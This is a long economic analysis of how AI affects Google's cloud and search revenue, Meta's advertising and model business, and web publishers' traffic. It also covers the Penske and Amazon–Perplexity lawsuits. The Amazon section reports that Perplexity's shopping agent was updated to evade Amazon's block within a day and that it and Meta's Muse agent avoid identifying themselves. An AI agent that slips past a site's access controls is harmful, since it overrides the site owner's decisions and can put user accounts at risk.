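Google Cloud doubled its revenue in a year when, Menlo Ventures estimates, Google's own models lost more than half their share of US business spending on models. The cloud business therefore seems to be growing mainly by supplying computing, some of it to companies that compete with Google's models. Anthropic, for example, is a Google Cloud customer that competes with Google's Gemini models, and Google owns a stake in it.

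Alphabet does not publish how much of Cloud's revenue comes from AI developers, but Anthropic's accounts give a rough upper limit for one of them. Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter, and it has other suppliers besides Google. If Google had received the whole amount, it would have made up about a third of Cloud's revenue and equaled nearly two-thirds of Cloud's $15.6 billion increase from a year earlier. A few customers of this size could therefore account for much of the growth. The limit is rough because a customer that buys chips outright may spread their cost over several years, while Google records the sale at once.

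Outsiders might not learn of such dependence from Alphabet's reports. American accounting rules require a company to disclose any customer that supplies 10 per cent or more of its total revenue. For Alphabet, that is $12.8 billion a quarter, so a single customer could provide 40 per cent of Cloud's revenue without reaching the threshold.

Cloud's backlog, the contracted revenue that Google has not yet recorded, grew from $155 billion in September 2025 to $567.7 billion a year later. The latest total equals more than four years of Cloud revenue at the current rate and includes $16.8 billion from Crux AI, a joint venture in which Google holds a minority stake. When the backlog stood at $240 billion at the end of 2025, Google said that it came from a wide range of customers (Alphabet's *2025 Q4 Earnings Call*). Even with many customers, a few could still account for most of the money, as with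 Anthropic's own sales.

The backlog depends on customers being able to pay, and Anthropic, for one, would struggle to pay for its computing if its sales stopped growing. Sales of TPU systems, which Alphabet called a meaningful contributor to Cloud's growth, add another uncertainty. A customer that rents computing pays every month, but one that buys $2 billion of chips might not order again for two years. Cloud's revenue could therefore fall in a quarter with few deliveries even if no customer had left.

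For now, Google could probably find other buyers for any computing capacity that a developer gave up. According to StatementDog's *Google (GOOG) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*, a Chinese summary of the July earnings call, demand has exceeded Google's capacity, and the company has had to use other companies' data centres in the meantime. This excess demand protects Google if one developer loses out to rivals and fails, but much less if demand for AI falls generally, because developers would then cut back together.

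### Forecasts of search's decline

Investors have worried since 2023 that chatbots would draw searches away from Google. Silverio (2026), in *How Is AI Really Impacting Google?*, describes two falls in Alphabet's share price linked to this worry. In February 2023 the shares fell nearly 8 per cent in a day after Bard, Google's first chatbot, gave a wrong answer in a promotional advertisement. They fell more than 7 per cent in May 2025, after the Apple executive Eddy Cue said searches in the Safari browser had declined as people turned to AI. But search revenue growth then increased, reaching 19 per cent in early 2026.

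The research firm Gartner was more specific, predicting in February 2024 that the volume of searches on traditional search engines would drop 25 per cent by 2026. Google's searches have grown instead. Gartner could reply that many of them now take place in AI Mode, which is closer to a chatbot than to a traditional search engine. The distinction matters little to Alphabet as long as Google can sell advertisements in both.

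The third scare was the largest. On 29 October 2026, the day after the third-quarter results, Alphabet's shares fell 12.6 per cent, their worst day since the company went public in 2004. Unlike the earlier two scares, this one followed an actual slowdown in search revenue, which Google had admitted was partly due to AI. But the size of the fall is a poor measure of the damage to search. David Wagner, a portfolio manager, stressed the fear of AI "cannibalizing the franchise", while Lango thought investors were reacting to how Alphabet was paying for its data centres.

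OpenAI says that ChatGPT handles a fifth as many search-like questions as Google, according to Rijo (2026) in *ChatGPT reaches a fifth of Google search volume as Taboola blames AI*. Google can lose share this way without losing searches. If it handles 100 searches for every 20 on ChatGPT, it has 83 per cent of the combined total, even if nobody would have typed any of those 20 into Google. Silverio similarly concludes that AI has enlarged the search market and reduced Google's share of it.

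A fifth of the volume brings in far less than a fifth of the money. At its holiday peak, ChatGPT's advertising was running at $3 billion a year, about 1 per cent of what Google earns from search. Losing valuable searches could still hurt Google before any rival earned much from them. If 1,000 searches earned Google $40, $20 of that might come from 50 searches about loans, insurance and travel. A chatbot that took those 50 would halve the revenue but reduce the number of searches by only 5 per cent. The number of searches is therefore a bad guide to whether the forecast is coming true.

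Revenue per commercial search, measured separately for AI Mode and ordinary search, would be a much better guide. Google has these figures but does not publish them. If the gap between the two narrowed as AI Mode gained advertisements, the 2026 slowdown would look like a temporary effect of changing formats. If the gap stayed wide while more searches moved to AI Mode, search revenue would probably start to fall. Advertisers' budgets in fields such as insurance and travel could show a loss of valuable searches earlier than Google's totals, which combine these fields with all others.

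Google's payments to partners are another useful measure, because Google would probably have to pay out a larger share of its advertising revenue if users were becoming harder to reach. It pays companies such as Apple to make it the default search engine, and it shares advertising revenue with the sites in its network. These payments rose about 10 per cent to $16.4 billion in the third quarter, which is about 20 per cent of advertising revenue, the same share as a year earlier. The courts' remedies in the search competition case could also change the payments, so a change in the share would not necessarily mean that users had become harder or easier to reach.

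Among the figures Alphabet publishes, paid clicks would probably give the earliest warning of an absolute decline in search advertising. If the cost per click rises by 4 per cent a year, search revenue will grow unless clicks fall by about 4 per cent. If clicks fell for several quarters while prices rose, Google would be relying on advertisers to pay more for fewer clicks.

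## Meta: an advertising company spending heavily on AI

Meta earns nearly all its revenue from advertising on Facebook, Instagram and its other apps, and it entered the AI boom without a cloud business. Even so, it plans to spend $135 billion to $145 billion on property and equipment in 2026, much of it for AI. If AI is undermining advertising, or if advertising revenue cannot cover the cost of AI, the signs should appear early at Meta.

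The table compares Meta's third quarters of 2025 and 2026. It draws on Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026), EconoTimes' *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth* (2026) and, for the 2025 quarter, the company's own release (Meta, 2025).

| Third quarter | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $51.2 billion | $64.6 billion |
| Advertising revenue | $50.1 billion | $63.1 billion |
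| Advertising's share of revenue | 97.7% | 97.6% |
| Growth in ads shown | 14% | 10% |
| Growth in average price per ad | 10% | 14% |
| Operating profit | $20.5 billion | $13.0 billion |
| Capital spending | $19.4 billion | $34.9 billion |
| Free cash flow | $10.6 billion | −$2.1 billion |

Advertising revenue grew 26 per cent and its share of the total hardly moved, so Meta shows no absolute erosion and almost no relative erosion. Daily users rose only 3 per cent, to 3.64 billion. The 10 per cent rise in ads shown therefore means about 7 per cent more ads per user, and the three factors multiply to give the growth in revenue:

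1.03 × 1.07 × 1.14 ≈ 1.26

More than half of the growth came from higher prices. In the first quarter of 2026, the number of ads had grown 19 per cent and their price 12 per cent (Meta, 2026), so Meta has come to rely more on price increases during the year. *Meta's CFO Susan Li has a new AI customer in mind* (Estrada, 2026) attributes the higher prices to better-performing ads and a stronger economy.

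Operating profit fell mainly because of a $9.9 billion charge for a settlement with US states over social media and teenagers' mental health. Without the charge, Meta would have kept 35 per cent of revenue as operating profit, compared with 40 per cent a year earlier. Costs would still have risen 36 per cent, faster than revenue. Estrada lists infrastructure and AI tokens from other companies among the causes of the increase, so Meta buys from AI developers it competes with.

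The legal charge probably explains little of the fall in free cash flow, because Meta will pay the states over a decade. Operations brought in $32.8 billion of cash, 9 per cent more than a year earlier, but capital spending rose 80 per cent. Meta must spend another $49 billion to $59 billion in the fourth quarter to meet its plan. If operations again bring in about half of revenue as cash, capital spending will exceed that cash by roughly $11 billion to $21 billion.

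*Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026) reported that Meta would create a new class of shares, partly to fund its AI work. The shares carry no votes, so Meta can sell them without weakening chief executive Mark Zuckerberg's control.

### How AI raises advertising revenue

When someone opens Instagram, the app can choose among thousands of posts and videos. A model estimates how likely the person is to watch, share or skip each one, and the app ranks them accordingly. If better rankings keep people in the app 5 per cent longer, Meta can show about 5 per cent more ads without making the feed more crowded.

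Meta also predicts how each user will respond to each ad. Many advertisers bid for a result, such as a sale, so Meta multiplies the bid by the estimated probability of that result and adjusts for the ad's quality. Suppose a shoe shop will pay $30 for a sale. If one viewer in 1,000 buys, a thousand views are worth $30 to the shop. If a better model finds an audience in which 1.2 viewers in 1,000 buy, a thousand views are worth $36. Meta can then charge up to 20 per cent more per view, and the shop still pays no more than $30 per sale. Meta's share of the extra $6 depends on how strongly other advertisers compete for the same people.

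Generative models help by producing the ads. A shop that once had one photograph and one line of text can now try 20 versions of an ad, and Meta can show each user the version most likely to work.

In an automated campaign, the advertiser supplies a product, a budget and a goal, and Meta chooses the audience, the placement and the bid. This makes advertising practical for small businesses without marketing staff, and each additional bidder tends to raise ad prices. But advertisers learn less about which customers respond and why, which makes it harder to move a successful campaign to another platform.

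### Experiments and company claims

The clearest experimental evidence is about ad text. In *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues at Meta trained a language model to write ads by rewarding text that resembled ads that had attracted clicks in the past. For ten weeks, about 35,000 advertisers were randomly assigned to receive suggestions from either this model or an older one trained only to imitate good ads. The new model raised the share of viewers who clicked by 6.7 per cent, which would turn a rate of 3 per cent into 3.2 per cent. The experiment compared two AI models, so it does not measure what AI adds to a human copywriter's work, and more clicks do not necessarily mean more sales.

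Online shops report purchases to Meta, which uses this data to predict what kinds of people will buy. *Estimating the Value of Offsite Tracking Data to Advertisers* (Wernerfelt, Tuchman and colleagues, 2022) found in experiments covering tens of thousands of advertisers that losing the data raised the typical cost of gaining a customer by about a third. The data gives Meta an advantage that a new advertising platform would need time to match, but a strict privacy law could take much of it away.

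Meta's own statements cover more of the business but are harder to check. Meta (2025) told investors that better recommendations had increased time spent on Facebook by 5 per cent in the third quarter of that year. It also said advertisers were spending at a rate of more than $60 billion a year through its fully automated tools. Most of these advertisers would probably have spent a lot on Meta without the tools. If automation raised their spending by 10 per cent, for example, about $5.5 billion of the $60 billion would be new.

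In October 2026 Meta reported that its Muse language models, which it now sells, could process content more cheaply. EconoTimes' *Meta Reports Offline AI Gains* (2026) noted that this result came from offline evaluations, which test a model outside the live service. The savings may not carry over to a service with billions of users.

We cannot tell from this evidence how much of Meta's 26 per cent growth came from AI. Revenue grew just as fast a year earlier, when capital spending was little more than half as large. The models that rank posts and ads differ from the general-purpose models, such as Muse, that Meta builds to compete with OpenAI and Anthropic, and Meta does not publish how it divides its spending between them. Growth in advertising is a much better reason for spending on ranking than for spending on Muse.

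### What Meta sells to businesses

On 28 September 2026 Meta (2026) announced the Meta Enterprise Platform and hired Chirantan Desai, a former chief executive of the database company MongoDB, to lead it. PYMNTS's *Meta Is Coming for Enterprise AI* describes an earlier Meta business unit as one response to the pressure of the company's capital spending. Susan Li, Meta's chief financial officer, expects the opportunity to develop over several years and says Meta will invest more as customers show demand.

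Businesses can already buy access to Muse models by the token. The prices below come from ModelIndex.ai's *Muse Wonder API Pricing & Speed* (2026) and EconoTimes' *Meta Prices Muse Ember at $0.10 Per Million Input Tokens* (2026). The last column gives the cost of running an agent that reads 10 million tokens and writes 1 million.

| Model | Reading, per million tokens | Writing, per million tokens | Agent's task |
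|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Wonder | $4.00 | $20.00 | $60.00 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | $1.25 | $4.25 | $16.75 |
| Muse Ember | $0.10 | $0.50 | $1.50 |

Ember's prices triple for requests over 200,000 tokens. Wonder costs as much as Anthropic's Opus 5.5 for this task, but it scored 50.0 on the programming test ProgramBench, against 70.5 for Opus, according to Le Fil IA's *Meta lance Muse Wonder et Muse Wonder Full* (2026). A stronger version, Muse Wonder Full, beat Opus on a different programming test. Meta offers it only in its own coding tool, to subscribers who pay $50 or $200 a month, so other companies cannot yet build products on it. Meta's clearest advantage is therefore in cheap models, where it also faces the most competition.

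Meta's other main product for businesses is an agent that answers their customers on WhatsApp, Instagram and Messenger. Meta also wants it to take bookings, orders and payments. When it launched in June, businesses could use it for free, with paid subscriptions to follow, according to The Star's *Meta enters enterprise AI race with new business agent* (2026). *Meta Launches Global AI Business Agent with 1M Pilots and Enterprise Pricing* reports that larger companies pay according to use, and that the agent had more than a million installations in pilot programmes in India, Mexico and Brazil, but a business that installs a free tool may not pay for it later.

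These agents could earn Meta more through advertising than through fees. Many businesses buy ads that open a WhatsApp chat. If 100 chats lead to five sales when staff reply the next day and to eight when an agent replies immediately, the business can afford to bid 60 per cent more for each chat. Meta would record the extra spending as advertising revenue.

Zuckerberg also told investors in July that Meta planned to sell computing capacity to businesses, according to Enterprise DNA's *Meta Pivots to Enterprise AI With Agents and Compute* (2026). Meta has not disclosed prices, customers or revenue for the plan.

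Meta also does not report separate revenue for its models or business agents. Its total revenue outside advertising was $1.5 billion in the third quarter of 2026. A year earlier, according to figures in PPC Land (2025), this revenue came mainly from paid WhatsApp messages, subscriptions, headsets and smart glasses. Even if fees for business AI made up half of the $1.5 billion, they would equal less than 5 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the same quarter.

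### From Llama to Muse

Selling access to models is a reversal for Meta. From 2023 it published the weights of its Llama models, and Zuckerberg wrote in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* (2024) that this would not hurt its revenue because "selling access to AI models isn't our business model". He also expected outside developers to improve the technology and did not want Meta to depend on a competitor's closed model.

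Meta then kept its first Muse models closed. It released Muse Spark Open on 15 October 2026. Chen (2026) describes this release as a change of direction in *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions*, but Meta had already published a smaller model, Muse Glimmer, in August. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) reports that Muse Spark Open can run on two powerful desktop computers. The model's licence has some commercial restrictions but lets many developers use it for free.

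Meta now publishes some of its models and keeps the best ones closed. Muse Spark 1.2 is open, according to PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026), while Meta sells version 1.3. Kitson's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (2026) reports that Muse Wonder also remains closed for security and performance reasons.

The policy also makes commercial sense. Several other companies host Muse Spark Open, and if Meta published Wonder, they could host that too and undercut Meta's price. Publishing an older model loses Meta fewer sales, and it gives American businesses an alternative to the Chinese models that dominate open-weight use.

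Safety is also a reason for caution, since Meta cannot withdraw a model once people have downloaded it, and users can weaken its safeguards with further training. Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training for this reason. Commercial and safety motives currently favour the same policy, so it is hard to tell which matters more. If Meta still refused to publish Wonder after rivals had released equally capable open models, commercial motives would be the more likely explanation.

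### Can advertising pay for the AI?

The optimistic view is that AI strengthens Meta's advertising business and chatbots do not replace it. People open Instagram to see friends and be entertained, which a chatbot that answers questions does not offer. Meta can also use a better prediction model immediately across advertising worth about $250 billion a year, so each 1 per cent gain adds about $2.5 billion a year without any new customers.

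A chatbot could still reduce the time people spend on Meta's apps without lowering its user figures, because someone who cuts their Instagram use from an hour a day to 20 minutes still counts as a daily user. The number of ads shown per user has continued to rise, which suggests that Meta has not lost much of its users' time so far, but it could also have shown more ads per minute.

The pessimistic view is that Meta is taking more risk than other large AI companies because advertising must pay for nearly everything. If Meta spends $140 billion in 2026 on equipment that lasts six years on average, its annual costs rise by about $23 billion. Quarterly advertising revenue is $13 billion higher than a year ago, or about $52 billion over a year. If Meta keeps 60 cents of each additional dollar, it gains $31 billion, which covers the equipment only if AI caused most of that growth. If AI caused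 a third of it, the gain from AI is about $10 billion. A second year of similar spending would add another $23 billion to annual costs.

Advertisers also tend to cut their budgets in a recession, but Meta would still have to pay for its data centres. A 10 per cent fall in advertising revenue would have cost Meta $6.3 billion in the third quarter, more than a quarter of its operating profit before the legal charge.

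Much of the return also depends on products that have barely begun to earn money. More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up Muse, a personal agent built on the models of the same name, within six weeks of its launch. About a quarter of them use it on any given day. Zuckerberg wants it to use computing power ten times more efficiently within a year and hopes for high profits within several years, according to 东方财富网's *Muse点燃AI增长新叙事！Meta财报会* (2026). Meta's record with new products is mixed. Its virtual-reality business still loses money, and Meta is moving some of that investment to AI.

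Alphabet's advertising is growing less than half as fast as Meta's, but Alphabet can rent out computing capacity that its own products do not need, and its cloud customers have signed long contracts. If Muse failed, Meta would have to find uses for its data centres in advertising or build a cloud business quickly.

Meta could best test the optimistic view by keeping a small random group of users on older models for a year and publishing the difference in revenue. If new models raised revenue by more than they cost, and users stayed as long as before, the case for the spending would be much stronger. If the optimistic view is right, Meta's published accounts should show revenue again growing faster than costs, and free cash flow recovering without deep cuts to investment.

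The pessimistic view would gain support if Meta's free cash flow stayed negative after capital spending levelled off, or if the price per ad fell while Meta showed each user more ads, because Meta would then be using volume to make up for weaker demand. Sales to businesses could make Meta less dependent on advertising, but at the present level of advertising revenue, other revenue would need to rise from $1.5 billion to $7 billion a quarter to supply even a tenth of the total.

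## Web publishers and online shops: when AI answers or acts for the visitor

A recipe site or local newspaper earns advertising income only when people visit its pages. If an AI answer replaces the visit, the site loses that income, so advertising income is more likely to fall in absolute terms at these publishers than at Google or Meta. Online shops that sell advertising face a similar problem when customers send AI agents to shop for them.

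### The exchange between websites and search engines

For about two decades, websites have let search engines copy and index their pages for free, and search engines have sent them visitors in return. If a site earns $20 from advertisers per thousand visits, 50,000 visits from Google bring in $1,000. Visitors may also subscribe or come back without using Google. An AI answer breaks this exchange because the search engine still uses the site's work, but the reader may have no reason to visit.

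In *The challenge of AI encroachment into online search and advertising*, a working paper for the Brussels think tank Bruegel, Martens (2025) describes the internet as a two-way messaging system. Users send queries to find pages and products, and producers send advertisements to reach users. Data from users' searches and browsing improves the targeting of the advertisements, and the resulting revenue pays for many free services. An AI answer saves users from reading the pages, but it also draws their attention away from the original content and the advertisements. Someone planning a trip to Lisbon might once have visited six sites and seen a hotel advertisement on each. If they read one AI answer instead, the hotels lose six chances to reach them and all six sites lose income.

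Martens also expects AI to make search more competitive. In Martens's view, AI models lack the data advantage that tends to make search a monopoly, although developers could create one by collecting data from their own users. Answer engines might therefore weaken Google's position, which regulators have so far done little to change. Publishers would not necessarily benefit, because a site earns nothing from an answer if the reader doesn't click through, whether Google or a rival wrote it.

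### How many visits AI answers cost

In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026), the Pew Research Center analysed the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025, including 68,879 Google queries. About 18 per cent of the searches produced one of Google's AI Overviews. People clicked on a search result in 8 per cent of visits to pages with an overview and 15 per cent of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a source cited in the overview only 1 per cent of the time.

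This comparison can't show that the overviews caused the difference. Google shows them more often for questions, and someone who asks how long to boil an egg may be unlikely to click anyway. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for the wording of queries and each person's habits, but they make no causal claim. They also retrieved the results pages in April, so Google may have shown something different when people searched in March.

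*Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026) gives a much better estimate, from a randomised experiment. Agarwal and Sen recruited 1,065 Americans who used Chrome on a desktop computer and recorded their searches for two weeks. A browser extension removed the overviews for a randomly chosen group and moved the other results up to fill the space. More than 95 per cent of participants noticed no change or were unsure. The table converts the averages to figures per thousand searches that triggered an overview.

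| Per 1,000 searches | Overview shown | Overview hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaid clicks to outside websites | 380 | 610 |
| Searches without such a click | 720 | 540 |
| Clicks on advertisements | 20 | 20 |

The overviews therefore reduced visits to websites by 38 per cent. On searches that triggered no overview, the two groups clicked about equally often, which is good evidence that the overviews caused the difference. Nearly all the effect came from overviews at the top of the page, where more than 80 per cent of them appeared.

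If advertisers pay $2 per click, Google earns $40 from these thousand searches with or without the overview. If websites earn $20 per thousand visits, their income falls from $12.20 without the overview to $7.60 with it. The experiment measured advertising clicks less precisely, so Google may lose a little too, but publishers clearly bear most of the loss.

The loss across all searches is smaller, an estimated 15 per cent of the visits Google sends to websites, because overviews appeared on only about 42 per cent of searches. If they appeared on 70 per cent and had the same effect on each search, the loss would be about 26 per cent. A third group, whom the extension sent to Google's conversational AI Mode, clicked on even fewer sites, but so many participants dropped out or evaded the change that this result is only suggestive.

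Traffic data from a single large website show how easy it is to blame AI for too much. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, studied about 500,000 Wikipedia articles that exist in both English and German. Google gave all US users AI Overviews in May 2024, but it did not introduce them by default in the European Union until 2025. Average search visits to the English articles fell 15.7 per cent between the months before May and the rest of the year, while visits to the German versions fell 10.8 per cent. If English visits would otherwise have fallen as much as German ones, the loss due to overviews is:

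1 − (0.843 / 0.892) ≈ 5.5%

A comparison with French articles puts the loss of visits at 4.8 per cent. A simple before-and-after comparison would have made the loss look about three times as large, perhaps because people search less in some seasons. Even so, the estimated loss is about 100 million visits a month.

Only about 40 per cent of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States. If the whole loss fell on American readers, their visits from search dropped by 12 to 14 per cent, close to the 15 per cent found in the experiment. The match is partly luck, because Google was also introducing AI overviews in other countries during 2024 and was still changing which searches triggered them.

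Some sites may gain from AI Overviews. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite research that found comments on Reddit increased after its communities were exposed to AI Overviews, possibly because the overviews often link to Reddit.

### Google's reply

Google argues that AI answers lead people to search more and that the visits they send to websites are of higher quality. Nick Fox, a Google executive, said in July that AI search sends billions of clicks every week, according to a headline in a digest by the marketing agency Anicca (2026). Websites could still be losing visits, because Google might have sent more clicks without AI.

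The experiment does not support the claim about quality. Agarwal and Sen write in ProMarket that participants who clicked spent about as long on the site, and left immediately about as often, whether or not they saw overviews. A later version of their study put the loss of clicks slightly higher, at 39.8 per cent.

Google's claim about search volume is more plausible. The experiment found no change in how often people searched, but two weeks is a short time for habits to change, and Google's searches are growing quickly. If searches grew by 15 per cent while clicks per search fell by 15 per cent, websites would lose about 2 per cent of their visits from Google. However, some of that growth would probably have happened without AI.

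Participants also found searching no easier with the overviews than without them. This weakens the argument that users get a better service in exchange for publishers' losses, although a survey at the end of two weeks might fail to detect a few seconds saved on each search.

Search-marketing firms publish many other estimates of lost clicks. These deserve more caution because the firms often study their own clients or a chosen list of search terms, and they sell help with the problem they are measuring.

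### From lost visits to lost income

There is much less evidence about revenue. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) mentions two extreme cases. The music site Stereogum attributed a 70 per cent fall in its advertising revenue to AI Overviews, and the travel blog The Planet D closed after losing 90 per cent of its traffic.

Overviews are unlikely to be the only cause of losses this large. Even if all of a site's visitors came from Google and every relevant search triggered an overview, the experiment's average effect would reduce its visits by 38 per cent. The effect is surely larger than average for some subjects, but a site can also lose traffic because Google ranks it lower or because readers move to chatbots or social media.

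Still, a site can fail after losing much less than 90 per cent of its traffic. Suppose a travel site earns $100,000 a year from advertising, spends $90,000 and gets 60 per cent of its visitors from Google. A 15 per cent fall in visits from Google would reduce its revenue to $91,000 and its profit to $1,000. A 38 per cent fall would reduce its revenue to about $77,000, and the site would have to cut its costs or close.

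Across publishers as a whole, higher ad prices may have offset some of the lost visits. Google's revenue from ads on other companies' sites, for example, held steady even though it showed fewer ads. It is well established that visits have fallen in absolute terms. Revenue has plausibly fallen at many individual sites too, but it is not yet clear whether publishers' combined revenue has.

Advertisers have not stopped spending. Digital Content Next, a trade body for publishers, noted that Google and Meta's combined advertising revenue had passed an annual rate of $500 billion, which it said was half of the global market. By the third quarter of 2026, that rate was about $580 billion.

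### Who gets paid

Publishers can block AI companies' crawlers, the programs that copy web pages, but a site that does this alone usually gains little. If ten sites explain how to remove a wine stain and one blocks the crawlers, the AI can rely on the other nine, and the site that blocked them still loses visits. Being cited brings few visits either way, as Agarwal and Sen found that links within overviews supplied only about 8 per cent of clicks. Blocking also cannot protect pages that others have already copied. Many AI developers use Common Crawl's archive of web pages, and Digital Content Next has sent Common Crawl a legal notice objecting to its collection and redistribution of publishers' work.

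Some publishers instead license their content to AI companies. The price depends largely on how much worse the AI would be without that content. Reddit, which has an agreement to share data with Google, is in a strong bargaining position because few other sites have so many ordinary people discussing products and problems. But according to Agarwal and Sen, it has hesitated to renew the agreement. A small recipe site has almost no bargaining power, since its absence would hardly change the answers. Agarwal and Sen warn that licensing could therefore concentrate money and visibility among publishers that are already powerful, and make them financially dependent on Google.

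Publishers can also try to charge for each page a crawler copies, but a flat fee is hard to set. Suppose an AI company pays one cent to copy a page and uses it in 10,000 answers. If those answers replace 500 visits worth a total of $10 in advertising, the publisher receives one cent for a $10 loss. A fee for each answer that uses the page would match the loss more closely, but the publisher would depend on the AI company to count those answers honestly.

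Subscriptions make a publisher less dependent on advertising but not necessarily on search. If one visitor in 2,000 takes out a $100 subscription, a thousand visits bring in $50 of subscription revenue on top of the $20 from advertising. A site that finds new subscribers through Google could then lose more subscription revenue than advertising revenue when search traffic falls. A newspaper whose readers come directly to its site or app is much better protected.

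Digital Content Next reports that A.G. Sulzberger, the publisher of the New York Times, says less than 1 per cent of investment in AI goes to the content used to train it. Sulzberger is an interested party, and the figure does not show what a fair share would be. But it is consistent with a market in which developers must pay for chips and electricity and have been able to get much of their text for free.

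### Penske's lawsuit against Google

Penske Media, which owns *Rolling Stone* and *Billboard*, sued Google over AI Overviews in 2025. CJR (2025), a journalism magazine, pointed to two rulings that June to explain why Penske used competition law instead of copyright law. One federal judge ruled that Anthropic did not break the law by training Claude on copyrighted books, and another threw out a case by authors against Meta.

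Penske's argument begins with the old exchange, which it calls the "fundamental fair exchange" behind the open internet. In a February 2026 filing, described by PPC Land (2026), it argued that Google uses its search monopoly to force publishers to supply its AI without payment. A publisher that could get visitors elsewhere might refuse these terms, but leaving Google's search results would hurt it far more than the overviews do. Google asked the court to dismiss the case. It says the overviews are a lawful improvement to its product and denies coercing publishers or harming competition, according to The Fashion Law's *Google Says AI Overviews Aren’t Anticompetitive in Bid to Dismiss PMC Suit* (2026).

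On 20 March Amit Mehta, the judge in the case, dismissed a similar suit by the owners of small newspapers in Arkansas and Mississippi. Law360's *Google Defeats News Publishers' Antitrust Suit Over AI Tools* (2026) reported that he found they lacked standing, the legal right to bring the claim, and had not plausibly shown that Google had monopoly power in online news. The point about online news should matter less to Penske, because its case rests on Google's power in search, where Mehta found a monopoly in 2024. Penske may find it harder to establish standing, because it is neither a rival search engine nor an ordinary user of one. The Capitol Forum's *Dismissal of News Publisher Suit Against Google’s AI Summaries Is Setback* (2026) described the ruling as a setback for Penske but not fatal to its case.

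Mehta has since refused a request for oral argument from Penske and Chegg, a homework-help company with a related suit, according to MLex's *Chegg, Penske Media denied US motion for oral argument*. He does not appear to have ruled yet on whether either case can go ahead.

Even if Penske won, it might not get its visitors back. A court could order Google to pay publishers or let them opt out, but neither would make more people click. Agarwal and Sen suggest that Google could make links to sources much more prominent. Their results also suggest that moving the overviews lower on the page would help, but they did not test this directly, and the overviews that Google now places lower may answer different kinds of questions.

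### Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity

Amazon's conflict with Perplexity, an AI search company, is about software that shops for customers. Perplexity's web browser, Comet, has an optional assistant that can find and buy products. The assistant sends screenshots of the user's browser to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to click. The user's own browser handles all communication with Amazon.

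Amazon had told Perplexity before Comet's release that it would not allow such tools in its store. PPC Land reported that, according to Amazon's complaint, Amazon put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025 and Perplexity released an update that evaded it within 24 hours. Perplexity also declined to make the assistant identify itself, which would have let Amazon recognise and block it. Amazon sued in November under federal and Californian anti-hacking laws, arguing that an intruder who uses code is no different from one who uses a lockpick.

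Perplexity called the suit a "bully tactic". It said Amazon wanted to stop customers from using agents because agents don't see its advertisements, according to InternetUA's *Компанія Amazon програла у суді справу про заборону інструментів ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Reuters report. In its complaint, Amazon instead stressed the security of customers' accounts. Both concerns may be real, since an agent logged in to a customer's account can create a security risk and ignore advertisements.

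In March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney ordered Perplexity to keep its agents out of Amazon's password-protected accounts while the case continued. MediaPost's *Judge Bans Perplexity Shopping Agent From Amazon* quotes her view that Perplexity's Comet browser entered them "with the Amazon user’s permission but without authorization by Amazon". The Ninth Circuit appeals court paused the order about a week later and overturned it on 4 August.

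The appeal depended on who "accesses" Amazon's computers. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) explains that the federal law applies to a person who intentionally accesses a computer without permission. The judges considered the assistant a tool, so the customer was the one accessing Amazon's computers. Perplexity's servers only received screenshots and sent instructions, which was not enough to count as access. The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make ordinary people criminals for using an AI browser.

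The decision is narrow. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) points out that a court might treat an agent differently if its own servers contact the shop directly, and that Amazon can still enforce its terms of service. In an earlier case, the data company hiQ won a ruling from the same appeals court that copying public LinkedIn profiles was not hacking. But after another judge found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, it accepted a judgment that included $500,000 in damages and a permanent ban.

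Amazon asked the appeals court to reconsider and lost again on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). On 21 September it filed an amended complaint that relies more on contract law. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the complaint also accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with data from Perplexity's own servers. If Amazon could show that those servers did contact Amazon's, the reasoning of the August decision would no longer fit the facts. The case is back in the lower court, and Perplexity's assistant can keep shopping on Amazon for now.

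On 20 September, without waiting for the courts, Amazon began blocking Muse, Meta's personal agent, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service. Amazon says that Muse does not identify itself, appears to store customers' login details and bypasses the personalised parts of its shopping pages. Meta had said at Muse's launch that the agent cannot see passwords or payment methods. Amazon compares agents to food delivery apps, which it says should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. A counterargument is that customers don't normally need a shop's consent to send a friend there with a shopping list.

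A shop of Amazon's size can refuse agents because many customers will come to it anyway. A small shop that blocked them might lose the sale to a competitor. If agents become a common way to shop, small shops will probably have to accept them on whatever terms the agents' owners set.

### What agents do to a shop's advertising

Many online shops sell places in their search results to the brands they stock. These sponsored listings work much like Google's search advertisements, except that the shop also earns money when the product sells.

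Suppose 100 shoppers each click on a sponsored listing for running shoes in an online shop, ten of them buy, and the seller makes $20 on each pair before advertising costs. The seller can afford up to $2 a click, so the shop earns up to $200 from advertising. Now suppose half of the shoppers send agents instead. If the agents skip sponsored listings, the shop sells only 50 clicks and earns up to $100. If they open every listing to compare products but are not influenced by the advertisements, the shop still sells 100 clicks, only five of which lead to an extra sale. The seller can then afford only $1 a click, and the shop again earns up to $100.

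Agents can reduce the shop's advertising income even if it sells as many shoes as before. Amazon, which earns tens of billions of dollars a year from advertising, could lose a lot this way.

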